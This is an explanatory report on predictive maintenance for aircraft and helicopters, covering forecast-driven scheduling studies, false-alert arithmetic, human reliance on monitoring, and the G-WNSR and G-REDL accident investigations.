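Many of an airline's parts need the same maintenance slots. In a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, De Pater simulated ten years of maintenance for 20 aircraft with two engines each. The engine data also came from a simulator, C-MAPSS. After each daily flight, a neural network gave a single estimate of each engine's RUL. Each aircraft had a slot every 10 to 20 days, the fleet could have only one additional engine job a day, and staff needed at least a week to prepare for it.

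De Pater's method schedules maintenance only after an engine's estimated remaining useful life falls below an alarm threshold, so that small changes in the estimates do not keep moving the dates. The program then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor to get a target day, and looks for a maintenance slot before that day. A search algorithm chose the threshold and safety factor that gave the lowest simulated cost. The simulation set the cost of a planned replacement at 10,000 units, a failure at 50,000 and a change of date at 5,000.

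The search produced a threshold of 49 days and a safety factor of 0.44. An estimate of 48 days therefore gives a target 21 days away. In one simulated week, an engine had an estimated 31 days left and a target 14 days away, and the program booked a slot 9 days away. The engine would actually have lasted 33 days, so the airline gave up 24 days of use. Another engine's replacement was postponed by 12 days because its hangar slot went to an engine from a different aircraft.

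With imperfect forecasts, an average of 13.6 engines failed in ten years across 1,000 simulation runs, about 1.6% of all replacements. Perfect forecasts would have cut the failures to 0.1 and the total cost by 19.7%. But some of that saving comes from earlier notice, because de Pater set the alarm at 70 days for the perfect forecasts and 49 for the imperfect ones.

De Pater also examined the 12 failures in one ten-year run. When the alarm came, the network overestimated the RUL of all 12 engines by 4 to 24 days. Every target day still fell before the actual failure, so replacing the engines by then would have prevented all 12. Six of the aircraft had no slot in time, and the other six had one on a day when the hangar was already booked for another engine. More hangar time could have prevented these failures even with the same forecasts.

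In another simulation, of 50 aircraft with one engine each, de Pater gave the planning program a probability distribution for each engine instead of one number. The best replacement date was usually close to the lower end of the engine's 99% interval. Failures averaged 0.003 in ten years, compared with 61.6 under a preventive schedule without forecasts, and costs were 53% lower. The earlier simulation had 13.6 failures, but its fleet was different, so comparing the two does not show how much the distribution itself helped. Similar results in a real fleet would require engines that behave much like those the network learned from.

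Spare parts make the problem harder. De Pater studied this using anonymised sensor records from aircraft cooling units, and planned maintenance for 13 wide-body aircraft with four units each. The minimum equipment list, the approved list of what may be inoperative at departure, lets these aircraft fly with three units working, or with two for up to ten days. The planner can therefore wait for a convenient slot when one unit fails.

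A removed cooling unit goes for repair and then returns to stock. If the stock is empty, the airline must lease a unit for a fixed fee plus a daily charge. The program weighs the cost of leasing against the cost of a hangar visit, the life left in the old unit and the chance that the aircraft will be grounded. In the simulated schedules, forecasts reduced the expected number of maintenance tasks over five years from 135 to 106, and costs were 30% lower than with preventive maintenance.

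### A planner trained by trial and error

De Pater's programs follow formulas that people wrote. In *Predictive Aircraft Maintenance*, another Delft dissertation and part of ReMAP, Lee (2022) instead trained a neural network to make the decision. Lee used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many decisions in a simulation, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to favour the decisions that score well.

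Lee's program reviews an engine every 30 flights. It receives the estimated chance that the engine will fail within one flight, two flights and so on up to 30. It then either chooses a flight for the replacement or waits for the next review. A planned replacement costs 1 unit, minus 0.01 for each flight of notice, since short notice makes preparation more expensive. A failure costs 2 units. Lee used 130 C-MAPSS engines to train the forecasting network and another 130 to train the planner.

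For one of these engines, the forecast gave a 0.5% chance of failure within 30 flights, and the program did not book a replacement. At the next review, the chance had risen to 81%. The program booked a replacement after 7 flights, and the engine would have failed after 18.

| Policy in Lee's simulation | Cost over 3,000 flights | Failures | All replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only after failure | 27.99 | 13.99 | 13.99 |
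| Replace at the mean estimated RUL | 25.23 | 10.87 | 14.00 |
| Learned planner | 17.84 | 0.62 | 14.89 |
| Perfect knowledge of RUL | 16.10 | 0 | 13.95 |

The learned planner cut costs by 29.3% and failures by 94.3% compared with replacement at the mean estimate. It used slightly more engines because it replaced them an average of 12.8 flights before they would have failed.

Replacement at the mean is an easy policy to beat, though, because it leaves no safety margin. More than three-quarters of the engines failed before their planned date. A better test would compare the learned planner with a simple rule that includes a margin, such as de Pater's safety factor. Lee's dissertation also doesn't model limits on hangar space or spares, which it leaves to future work.

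Lee handled the fleet problem separately, with a conventional optimisation program for landing-gear brakes. The program groups replacements when several brakes have similar RULs, so that one hangar visit can cover them all. In a case study, this reduced total maintenance costs by 20% compared with traditional strategies.

### Reasons that people can check

Lee's planning program gives a date but no reason for it. In three of Lee's examples, the estimated chance that the engine would fail before its scheduled replacement was 11.3%, 7.3% and 1.1%. Lee attributes the differences to the shape of each forecast, and points out that a fixed limit of 11% would have led to two of the engines being replaced too late. That may well be a good reason to vary the limit, but engineers would have to work out for themselves why the program allowed about ten times as much risk for one engine as for another.

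Koutas and Straub propose a rule that staff can read. It comes from a small decision tree with two choices, to replace the part now or at the next opportunity. If the airline waits, the part either fails in the meantime or survives until then. The rule is to replace it now if:

c × Δt < p × [F − P + c × (Δt − m)]

Here c is the long-run cost per flight, Δt is the number of flights until the next opportunity, and p is the chance of failure before then. F is the cost of a failure, P is the cost of a planned replacement, and m is the average number of flights the part would complete if it failed before the next opportunity. The left side is the value of the extra flights, and the right side is the expected cost of the risk.

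In the slot example, suppose the aircraft has reached the slot at 40 flights, and the latest forecast for the part has a mean of 60 more flights with a standard deviation of 20. The next slot is 20 flights away, and the chance of failure before it is 2.3%. At the long-run cost of 0.006 units per flight, waiting gains 0.12 units but risks about 0.21, so the planner should replace the part. If new readings had narrowed the standard deviation to 10, the risk would be almost zero, and the planner could wait and repeat the calculation at the next slot.

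With these costs, the rule is to replace the part if its chance of failing before the next slot is more than about 1.3%. An engineer who thinks that limit is wrong can trace it to the assumed cost of a failure or the part's usual life, and dispute those figures.

Koutas and Straub tested the rule on simulated parts with an average life of 225 time units. The untuned rule performed nearly as well as the best rules they had tuned on a million simulated lives. Rules tuned on only ten lives often did worse than the untuned one, because the tuning fitted chance features of those ten lives.

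They also tested a related rule for ordering spares on the C-MAPSS engines. The rule weighs the cost of storing a part that arrives too early against the cost of waiting for one that arrives late. In 100 repeated tests, each with 80 engines for training and 20 for evaluation, the untuned rule performed best or nearly best at every cost ratio they tried.

The replacement rule looks only one opportunity ahead, so parts tend to be replaced too early. It also handles one part at a time and assumes that a spare is available, so an airline would still need something like de Pater's program to allocate hangar time.

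Koutas and Straub acknowledge that reinforcement learning often performs best, but argue that it needs large amounts of data or an accurate model of wear, and that its lack of transparency is a serious drawback for safety-critical systems. But they compared their rule only with other simple rules, and Lee compared the learned planner only with the policies in the table. Nobody in these studies measured how much, if anything, an airline would lose by choosing the readable rule. Until someone does, the readable rule seems safer for an airline with few failure records, since its staff can at least find out its assumptions.

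### What a planner needs to see

Even a sound rule depends on people understanding the forecast. *Playful Probes for Design Interaction with Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Andrade and colleagues, 2022) describes a ReMAP workshop on how a planning tool should present RUL. The two participants were specialists in aircraft maintenance management who knew planning tools but did not plan maintenance every day. In a 74-minute session, they used an online mock-up rather than working software, moving coloured blocks for flights and maintenance jobs around a calendar to make room for work on a part with a short RUL.

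The mock-up showed the remaining useful life (RUL) as a number of hours with 90% confidence. Both participants found this hard to use and ended up treating the number as a fixed deadline. One admitted ignoring whether the confidence was 95% or 99%. They suggested a range, such as 65 hours plus or minus 6, and then sketched a probability curve on the calendar. They also wanted to know what kind of part it was, how a failure would affect the flight schedule and how much it would cost.

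The participants also described how their organisation divided the decision at the time. After a prognostic alert, someone who didn't know the schedule set a due date, for example within 10 days, based on the task and its criticality. The scheduler then kept to that date without judging the technical risk. One participant wanted to keep this division, saying "we don't want our planner to access the technical state of the plane".

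This spares the planner a safety judgement, but it makes the comparison in the slot example difficult. The planner sees only a deadline, and the person who knows the chance of failure does not know which slots are free. The participants thought that future decisions should consider both the chance of failure and the free slots. They suggested classifying parts by the consequences of failure, so that a planner could keep some parts, but never others, in use past their estimated life. An airline with a spare aircraft might accept a risk that would otherwise lead to a cancellation.

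Ribeiro and colleagues then changed the planning program they were developing. They shortened its horizon from six months to one, because forecasts of this kind help only with the next few days or weeks. They also added the flight schedule, made the due dates of forecast-driven jobs flexible, and let the planner lock a slot so that the program could not move it. Locking lets the planner act on information the program lacks. The program still does not account for how each maintenance decision affects operations and cost, although the participants had asked for this.

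The program uses reinforcement learning, but its choices are narrower than those of Lee's planner. For each job, it picks either the slot closest to the due date or the one that adds the least time on the ground, for instance because technicians will already have the right panel open. It schedules known faults first, in order of urgency, and jobs based on forecasts last. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on a plan built from real maintenance data for 16 aircraft, with simulated faults and forecasts over four weeks. Time on the ground and the gap between scheduled and due dates both fell during training, but the team did not compare the results with a human planner's schedule.

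Ribeiro and colleagues' display goes beyond the probability curve by showing the current forecast alongside every earlier one for the same part, so a planner can see whether the expected failure date has held steady or keeps changing. It can also show how long similar parts lasted after reaching a similar estimate. The researchers had not yet tested whether working planners would accept the tool.

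### Dates that nobody revises

The ReMAP researchers also asked what could go wrong between a forecast and the finished job. In February 2019, ten specialists from KLM, its regional airline and its maintenance company discussed the current process and then a future one built on condition monitoring. They identified about 150 hazards, insights and obstacles, from which Bieber and colleagues drew 39 operational hazards.

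Most of these hazards concern people rather than algorithms. The researchers' count has 12 entries for the staff who create maintenance tasks, 10 for mechanics and 7 for the future data team. The task creators might miss an alert, misunderstand it, fail to check it or ignore it because they distrust the system. Mechanics might inspect a part less carefully because they trust the system too much. Bieber and colleagues note that the specialists, who drew on the process they knew, found it harder to imagine hazards from technology that did not yet exist.

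A maintenance due date can become outdated, as in an incident that Bieber and colleagues recount from a report by UK accident investigators. In April 2017, a Boeing 787 lost cabin pressure on its way from London to Delhi. Eleven days earlier, mechanics had changed a component in the right-hand air-conditioning system. The day after that work, the aircraft's monitoring system sent an alert about a possible pressurisation leak. Maintenance control requested a leak check and allowed 15 days for it.

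The alert came back on each of the next 15 flights, but nobody brought the leak check forward. The operator later said that staff doubted the message because it had appeared intermittently on other aircraft. On the morning of the incident, an engineer deactivated the left-hand air-conditioning system, which the minimum equipment list allowed. The engineer's paperwork included the open request for the leak check on the right-hand system, but the operator did not require engineers to review it. The right-hand system then failed in flight, six days before the leak check was due, and the crew had to make an emergency descent.

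The alert concerned a fault that already existed, but a date based on a forecast can go wrong in the same way. Once the left-hand system was off, a failure on the right would have much worse consequences. In the slot example, a higher cost of failure calls for an earlier slot, but a planning program could choose the earlier slot only if someone had entered that the left-hand system was off. After the incident, the manufacturer changed the alert's logic to reduce false alarms, and the operator revised its procedure for handling the message.

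## What technicians do with an alert

An alert means that a reading has crossed a chosen level. It does not necessarily mean that the part has a fault, which is when it no longer meets its requirements. At the scheduled maintenance, the technician has to work out whether the part is faulty, and may mistakenly remove a good part or return a failing one to service.

### Alerts without a defect

In an FAA example, an operator removes a brake when 5% of its wear remains, rather than at the manufacturer's 2%. A technician who measures 4% will find nothing that the manufacturer would call a defect. The FAA calls the operator's figure an economic alert level, and advises that reaching it is not necessarily a fault until someone begins the corrective work.

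That wording affects whether the aircraft can fly. Mechanics normally have to repair or formally defer a recorded defect before the next departure. If every economic alert counted as a defect, an operator that acted early would ground its aircraft more often than one that waited for the manufacturer's limit.

The FAA also describes jobs that an operator does before any alert level is reached, to prevent a failure in service. A forecast often leads to this kind of job. A bearing with an estimated 80 hours left may look normal today, so the work order should specify whether the technician is to look for damage or replace the bearing regardless. Otherwise, a technician who expects damage may find none, close the job and leave the bearing in place.

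The FAA wants training to cover how staff recognise and respond to alerts, and which aircraft have the monitoring. In a mixed fleet, a technician may move a part from a monitored aircraft to an unmonitored one, where it will trigger no further alerts.

### How often an alert is right

Most alerts may be false, even when they are meant to signal real damage, because failing parts are rare. Suppose an airline monitors 100,000 parts, of which 100 will soon fail. If its model flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will produce 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones.

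| | Will soon fail | Will not soon fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts (4.3%) are right, and the rest send technicians to healthy parts. The model still classifies 98% of all parts correctly, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are right is:

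c × p / [c × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of parts that will soon fail, c is the share of those the model catches, and f is the share of healthy parts it wrongly flags. Catching all 100 failing parts would raise the share of alerts that are correct only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the share of healthy parts wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, because there would be about 100 false alerts instead of 1,998.

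The share of healthy parts that a model wrongly flags also depends on the period measured. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% at each review will flag about 2% over 20 reviews, if the errors are independent. An airline that reviews its data every day could therefore reach 2% within a month.

A 4.3% chance of failure is still 43 times the average for these parts, so the alert is a good reason to inspect. Suppose the technician recognises 90% of the failing parts and wrongly condemns 2% of the good ones. The technician will then remove 81 of the 90 failing parts and about 40 good ones, so two-thirds of the removals will be right. But the technician will also clear nine failing parts that the model had correctly flagged, and the airline's records may list those nine alerts as false.

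This calculation assumes that the inspection and the model make unrelated mistakes. If both depend on the same sensor, or on the same assumption about how the part fails, the inspection adds less protection than calculated.

### No fault found

If the airline removed every flagged part without inspecting it first, the workshop would receive 1,998 parts that were not about to fail. It would usually report these as "no fault found". Each unnecessary removal uses a spare, requires a test and gives technicians another reason to doubt the next alert.

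The verdict doesn't always mean the alert was wrong. Some faults appear only under flight loads, at certain temperatures or when a connector moves, and a bench test may not reproduce them. The technician may also have removed the wrong part. A brake removed at 5% will pass a test against the 2% limit, even though the alert did what the operator wanted. A bearing that would have failed in 80 hours may still work in the workshop. Counting every such result as a false alert would make a forecasting model look worse than it is.

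The FAA asks for reports when health monitoring misses a fault that it was certified to detect, and when a workshop cannot confirm a fault that the monitoring detected. Airlines that must run a continuing analysis and surveillance system, a programme for checking that their maintenance works, should connect health monitoring to it. Other operators should have a way to send these reports to the design approval holder and the FAA. If an operator reported only missed faults, the designer would have a reason to lower the alert levels, but no evidence of the extra work that the additional alerts would cause.

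### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A technician may replace a healthy part because of a false alert, or inspect a part carelessly because the system has raised no alert. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, and the staff who doubted the Boeing 787's pressurisation alert are an example.

No published experiment appears to have given aircraft technicians estimates of a component's remaining life and measured how they responded. The closest evidence comes from other people doing other tasks.

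In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the volunteers responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Someone who can't tell which alarms are true and responds to only a quarter of them will miss about three-quarters of the real problems. If only 4.3% of alerts are true, as in the example, a technician who responded at that rate would miss nearly all the real problems, although technicians usually have more time to investigate than the volunteers did.

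*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which volunteers relied too much on automation. They steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, volunteers noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring the gauges was their only task. A technician who checks monitoring data between other jobs is closer to the volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel.

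Explanations can help people decide when to accept a prediction. *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with workers at an electronics factory, who made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Some workers saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 12.0. In a similar test with radiologists examining chest X-rays, the gain was 4.7 points.

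These workers could look at the highlighted area and see whether it contained a defect. A technician with an alert about a gear deep inside a gearbox would have to take the gearbox apart to do the same. An explanation such as "the vibration at this frequency has risen" may help the technician choose the next test, but the experiment doesn't show that it would improve the decision.

### A failing bearing on a rescaled chart

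Two helicopter accidents show how hard it can be to act on a true warning. Both helicopters had conventional monitoring rather than a learned model, and in both cases people saw evidence of the damage but sent the helicopter back into service.

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter, registered G-WNSR, lost tail rotor control while landing on a North Sea gas platform. The helicopter turned 187 degrees and came to rest near the edge of the deck. None of the 11 people on board was hurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that if the helicopter had lost tail rotor control earlier in the flight, it would most likely have fallen into the sea.

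The tail rotor stops a helicopter's body from spinning. Pilots control it with pedals, which work through a hydraulic servo and a shaft that changes the angle of the rotor's blades. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) describes how the bearing between the servo and the shaft overheated and broke up, damaging the servo. The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had recorded the problem the day before the accident.

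The warning came from a measure of vibration energy between 15 and 20 kilohertz. The software divided each new reading by the average of 200 earlier readings from the same helicopter. A healthy bearing would give a ratio of about 1, and the limit was 1.75. On the last flight of 27 December, the ratio rose to just over 17.

That evening, a licensed engineer downloaded the data in Aberdeen. The main ground-station software showed everything in green. The bearing measure was in a separate tool, which Sikorsky had added in 2007 after an earlier bearing problem. This tool did not flag readings above the limit, so the engineer had to find them by looking at a chart.

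The chart made the two largest readings very hard to see. Its horizontal axis covered the 82 days since the last relevant maintenance, so the last hour, when both readings occurred, took up less than 0.05% of its width. Its vertical axis had stretched to fit the peak of 17, so the main visible sign of a severely damaged bearing was that the red limit line sat unusually low, at about a tenth of the chart's height.

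The engineer noticed the line and asked a colleague about it. The two engineers suspected, correctly, that a reading had gone over the limit, and tried to zoom in. In the main software, a user could zoom in by dragging the mouse to the right, either up or down. In the separate tool, dragging down and to the right also zoomed in, but dragging up and to the right zoomed out. The manual described the downward movement, but nobody had documented the difference between the two programs. When the engineers couldn't enlarge the chart, they decided that the odd scale was probably a software glitch.

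The AAIB thinks each engineer's view reinforced the other's. They expected the zoom to reveal a peak, and when it didn't, they concluded there was none. The second opinion therefore added little protection, because both engineers had relied on the same faulty display.

The first engineer still had doubts and meant to tell the supervisor before releasing the helicopter, but forgot. Earlier in the shift, the police had called the engineer home after an attempted break-in. The AAIB considers the resulting distress a likely factor, along with the engineer's concentration on checking other safety-critical work. The engineer had relied on a mental note instead of a written entry, which would have stayed open until someone dealt with it.

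The operator's specialists in Norway, who also received the data, found the high readings the next day. When they called Aberdeen at 13:11, the helicopter had been stranded on the platform for more than four hours.

The engineers had the right suspicion, but the green display in the main software then appeared to contradict it. They never received a clear alert, so calling this under-reliance would be too simple. Telling them to trust HUMS more would not have explained the chart, and the green display was part of HUMS too.

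Sikorsky had released new ground software with a better display in May 2015. It listed every reading above its limit on the first page. The operator was trying it out, but the supporting changes to the maintenance manual did not appear until March 2017. The operator's flowchart also left out the bearing check, although engineers had learned it in training and did it routinely. After the accident, the operator corrected the flowchart and required a second licensed engineer to check the data before release.

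There was also little time to act, because the first high reading came only about four flying hours before the failure. The operator required a download at least every five flying hours, far more often than the 25 hours in UK guidance, but even a perfect review of every download could have come too late. EASA's later rule calls for three reviews within the warning period, which would mean one every 80 minutes for a four-hour warning.

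### What a lower limit cost

False alerts can put pressure on a manufacturer to raise an alert limit. In 2015, Sikorsky reviewed the bearing tool and raised the limit from 1.75 to 2.5 in its new software, because a manufacturing problem had been causing many false alerts. It restored the 1.75 limit after the accident. The change did not affect G-WNSR, whose engineers were using the older software and whose readings went far above both limits.

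Sikorsky and the FAA then had operators check the same bearing across the fleet. By April 2017, operators of 253 helicopters had reported back and removed 19 shafts for further examination. They removed ten after HUMS readings above 1.75, four after the bearing felt rough when turned by hand, and five after visual signs. In the tests that the AAIB describes, 18 of the 19 showed no unusual or advanced wear. So at most one of the ten HUMS alerts involved a bearing with such wear.

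Most operators would probably accept that result. A shaft matters little compared with a helicopter and the people in it, and nobody yet knew why the bearing had failed. But if the same rate of false alerts continued for years, technicians would get used to finding nothing, and someone would again have good reasons to raise the limit.

A better measurement can reduce false alerts without shortening the warning. Sikorsky found that moving the limit would not have given an earlier warning for G-WNSR, but that other vibration measures and new calculations would have extended the warning from four flying hours to just over 16. Sikorsky knew which bearing had failed when it developed these methods, so the 16 hours does not show how much warning they would give of the next failure. The AAIB does not report how often these methods produce false alerts.

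### One particle of metal

In the earlier accident, on 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of G-REDL, a Super Puma helicopter, broke apart over the North Sea and the rotor separated, killing all 16 people on board. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of the gearbox's planet gears, small gears that circle a central one. The only sign of the damage before the final flight was a particle of metal that an engineer had found 36 flying hours earlier.

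One of the gearbox's chip detectors serves the epicyclic module, the upper part that holds the planet gears, and another serves the main module below. On 24 March, HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the upper detector, but the data card had not closed properly and the ground station showed no alert. HUMS recorded another 170 warnings the next day, and this time the engineers saw them.

Engineers first inspected the detectors and found no particles. According to AeroSafety World (2012), a flight-safety magazine, they then replaced the body of the main module's detector because it seemed loose. After another alert, an engineer found one small particle on the upper detector. The particle did not seem unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head above the gearbox earlier that month. Even so, the operator began planning to replace the gearbox.

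Meanwhile, the engineers had phoned the manufacturer, Eurocopter, about an abnormal vibration trend in a different gear. The operator said they also mentioned the particle in the upper module during the call. Eurocopter's HUMS specialist understood that they had found several particles in the main module, and passed this on orally to a gearbox specialist. The investigators could not reconcile the operator's and manufacturer's later accounts of the call.

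The mistake about the particle's location mattered because the two modules needed different inspections. For a particle in the upper module, the manual called for mechanics to remove the module and look for more debris on a ring of magnets beneath it. Nobody did this. Eurocopter believed the operator had already completed the manual's inspections, while its email to the operator mentioned only a work card for classifying particles and a check of the rotor brake. The email advised that the helicopter could fly the next day if the debris covered less than 50 square millimetres and the engineers found nothing else abnormal.

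The particle measured 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres, far below that limit. The engineers compared it with the descriptions on the work card and decided it was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the card classed as unimportant. They also drained and filtered the gearbox oil and found no more metal. The operator cancelled the gearbox replacement and told its engineers to inspect the detectors after every shutdown for the next 25 flying hours.

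Those inspections found nothing, which must have seemed to confirm the decision, but finding one particle and then no more was weak evidence that the gear was sound. The debris limits were based on gradual flaking of a bearing or gear surface, which sheds many particles. After the accident, Eurocopter rewrote its procedure and warned operators that fatigue cracks produce few particles and grow faster than surface damage.

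Eurocopter had installed the magnets to keep debris from the upper module out of the main module, but they also trapped particles that might otherwise have reached the lower detector. This made the lack of a warning from that detector even less informative. Regulators had the magnets removed within weeks of the accident.

In this case, the engineers relied on the written limits and the manufacturer's advice, and both misled them. Cost does not obviously explain the decision, because the operator leased its gearboxes for a fixed charge per flying hour and could replace one early without paying more. A false vibration trend, caused by an error in the ground station, probably made matters worse by giving the operator and manufacturer a second problem to discuss in the same calls. The investigators found no complete written record of what each side had told the other.

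Eurocopter had a form for HUMS questions, on which operators recorded their query, any alerts and the relevant maintenance. G-REDL's operator used the form for another helicopter that same day, but handled G-REDL by phone and email. A form with a field for which detector had caught the particle might have exposed the misunderstanding while the helicopter was still on the ground.

### Clearing an alert by waiting

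A later case shows the same weakness in a monitoring period. In March 2011, engineers found small metal particles on the main module's detector in another Super Puma, G-REDN. After consulting the manufacturer, the operator monitored the helicopter closely for 25 flying hours. No more particles appeared, so the monitoring ended.

A routine inspection found three more particles 87 flying hours after the first discovery, and mechanics removed the gearbox. Jarvis and Sleight report that a planet gear had five areas of surface damage, the largest covering 20 square millimetres. Neither the cockpit nor HUMS had shown a warning. A monitoring period with no new signs can reassure a technician only if the damage would probably have produced one in that time.

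Fear of unnecessary removals had also affected which checks the manufacturer, then called Aerospatiale, supported. Laboratories can analyse oil samples for metal particles too small for a chip detector to catch. In 1986, Aerospatiale stopped supporting this method for its gearboxes. It accepted that oil analysis detected some failures early, but argued that the conventional checks were safe enough and said that careless use of the results had led to unjustified removals.

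A Puma accident in Brunei in 1980 suggests that the method could have been more useful. The helicopter's gearbox failed in much the same way as G-REDL's, and all 12 people on board died. The chip detector had collected a great deal of metal over the preceding six weeks, but maintenance staff misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term in the debris limits. The operator was also sending oil samples for analysis but did not get useful results in time. Investigators had the old results reanalysed using the Royal Air Force's procedure, which showed that a timely warning had been possible. Jarvis and Sleight recommended that Eurocopter add checks, such as analysis of the gearbox oil, to the existing ones.

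### An early trial of learned detection

By the time of the G-REDL accident, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) was already testing whether a learned model could find problems that fixed HUMS limits missed. It had commissioned the work in 2004, and GE Aviation carried it out over the next five years. The CAA published the results as Paper 2011/01, *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data*.

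Conventional HUMS compares each vibration measure with its own limit. GE's advanced anomaly detection method used data from many helicopters to build a model of normal behaviour for each gearbox component. It then compared new data with that model, using several measures together. For example, two measures on a healthy gear might usually rise and fall together. If one rose while the other fell, the combination could be abnormal even if both were within their limits.

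The method did not need examples of every failure, a considerable advantage when failures were so rare. It still needed a threshold for how unusual the data had to be before a technician investigated. When a result was abnormal, the method showed which measurements had made it so, which gave the technician somewhere to start.

GE reported that the method was better than conventional analysis at finding both mechanical problems and faulty instruments in two trial periods with helicopters in service. An industry group formed after the G-REDL accident endorsed the method and asked for it to be introduced in UK offshore operations as soon as possible.

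During the two trial periods, however, GE could not obtain a single workshop report on the gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration trends or metal in the oil. Without those reports, the researchers could often identify an unusual pattern but not learn what condition the part was in, so they could not establish how many of those gearbox alerts were right. They complained that the missing information was seriously hindering development.

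Jarvis and Sleight then had GE apply the same method to HUMS data from the helicopter G-REDL, and it detected no anomaly related to the failed gear. The gear's data was well within the fleet's normal range.

The likely reason is that bearing damage is hard to detect from vibration. Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and the HUMS manufacturer warned in training notes that a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to pick up a useful signal. Planet gears also move around inside the gearbox, which is one of several sources of noise. In every case of surface damage to these gears' bearings between the accident and August 2010, engineers found metal debris but the HUMS data showed no change in vibration. Ward and colleagues suggest that machine learning can find subtle signs that experienced people miss, but a model can only use what the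 sensors have recorded. Failures that give no alert are a separate problem for any plan to replace inspections with monitoring.

In 2012, a later CAA study applied the method to tail rotors. The method could detect defects, but probably not until near the end of the last flight before the failure. The AAIB notes in its account of G-WNSR that such a warning is useful only if someone receives it before the helicopter takes off again.

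### Learning which alerts were right

Workshop findings could have helped in all of these cases. When G-REDL crashed, its operator and Eurocopter had no formal process for returning workshop reports to the people who analysed HUMS data, although some arrived informally. Jarvis and Sleight recommended that the CAA add such a process to its guidance. They wanted operators to be able to show that the feedback worked, but did not think every removed part needed a report.

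A workshop also has to look for the right kind of damage. Eurocopter did not routinely send planet gears with surface damage to its laboratory, because it had concluded that this damage did not threaten the helicopter. It did examine one gear that an operator had removed in 2005, and found nothing unusual. A new examination after the accident showed that this gear was cracked. Jarvis and Sleight think Eurocopter might have acted on the danger at the time if the first examination had found the crack.

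The US military has had similar trouble showing what its predictions achieve. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, although Defense Department policy had called for it for about 20 years. The services did not consistently measure its effects, and the GAO made 16 recommendations for planning and evaluating the work. A service cannot work out how many failures it avoided from the number of parts it replaced early. It would need to link each forecast to what the mechanics did and what the workshop found.

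## When monitoring may replace a scheduled inspection

An airline can fit health monitoring to its aircraft without changing its maintenance programme. Technicians still do every scheduled inspection, and the monitoring only adds advice. If the monitoring misses a failing bearing, the next inspection may still find the damage. But if the airline has dropped or postponed that inspection because of the monitoring, the damage may go undetected for longer.

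In the FAA's terms, an operator seeks maintenance credit when it intends to use monitoring as its sole source of information for judging airworthiness and for changing how often or how thoroughly technicians inspect. The FAA must authorise that credit. Monitoring doesn't need authorisation when it is used only for jobs that the operator sets for itself and that have no influence on airworthiness. An airline that used engine data only to choose when to wash a compressor, for example, would probably need no permission. An operator can use monitoring in both ways on the same aircraft, and the FAA wants staff to know which uses are for credit.

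### Four fewer checks

In Rajamani's oil-debris example, a sensor in the oil line lets the manufacturer extend the interval between chip-detector checks from 100 hours to 500. This credit saves technicians four checks every 500 hours. The airline can compare the labour saved with the cost of changing to an engine that has the sensor.

To estimate the effect on safety, suppose, as before, that flaking becomes detectable 60 hours before a bearing fails, and that it can start at any point between checks. A check every 100 hours will then fall within the 60-hour warning in 60% of cases, and a check every 500 hours in only 12%. Suppose also that a technician who checks during the warning always finds the debris, that the sensor misses 5% of flaking bearings, and that its misses are unrelated to the timing of the checks.

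| Arrangement | Flaking bearings missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Check every 100 hours, no sensor | 400 |
| Check every 100 hours, sensor as extra advice | 20 |
| Check every 500 hours, with sensor | 44 |
| Sensor alone | 50 |
| Check every 500 hours, sensor dead and nobody aware of it | 880 |

The new arrangement cuts missed bearings from 400 to 44 for an airline that had no sensor. For an airline that already used the sensor as extra advice, taking the credit raises the number from 20 to 44. That airline may reasonably accept the increase in return for four fewer checks, but it should know that it is giving up some protection. If the sensor fails unnoticed, the airline is much worse off than under the original programme.

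These figures are invented, and the independence assumption overstates the benefit of combining the two methods, because both rely on detecting metal in the oil. Both could miss a fault that sheds very little metal, and adding one method to the other would then help much less than the table shows.

*Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, a review by Meissner, Wicke and Wende of the German Aerospace Center, says the usual test is whether a replacement detects the fault at least as well as the task it replaces. The sensor in the table passes easily, because the old check found only 60% of the bearings. But applying the test to a real task requires knowing how often technicians find the fault, which airlines may never have measured. The review therefore includes a benchmark of human performance among the things a developer should establish. It also found that regulators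 had written extensive rules for the hardware, but that guidelines on the minimum performance of a diagnosis or prognosis were still lacking.

### How MSG-3 selects a task

For most large aeroplanes, the chip-detector interval comes from MSG-3, a method that manufacturers, airlines and regulators use to decide what scheduled maintenance a new type needs. The first version appeared in 1968, for the Boeing 747. Rajamani, citing Nowlan and Heap, reports that major structural inspections took 4 million person-hours on the older DC-8, while similar work took 66,000 on the much larger 747. Rajamani attributes a big part of the difference to the new guidance.

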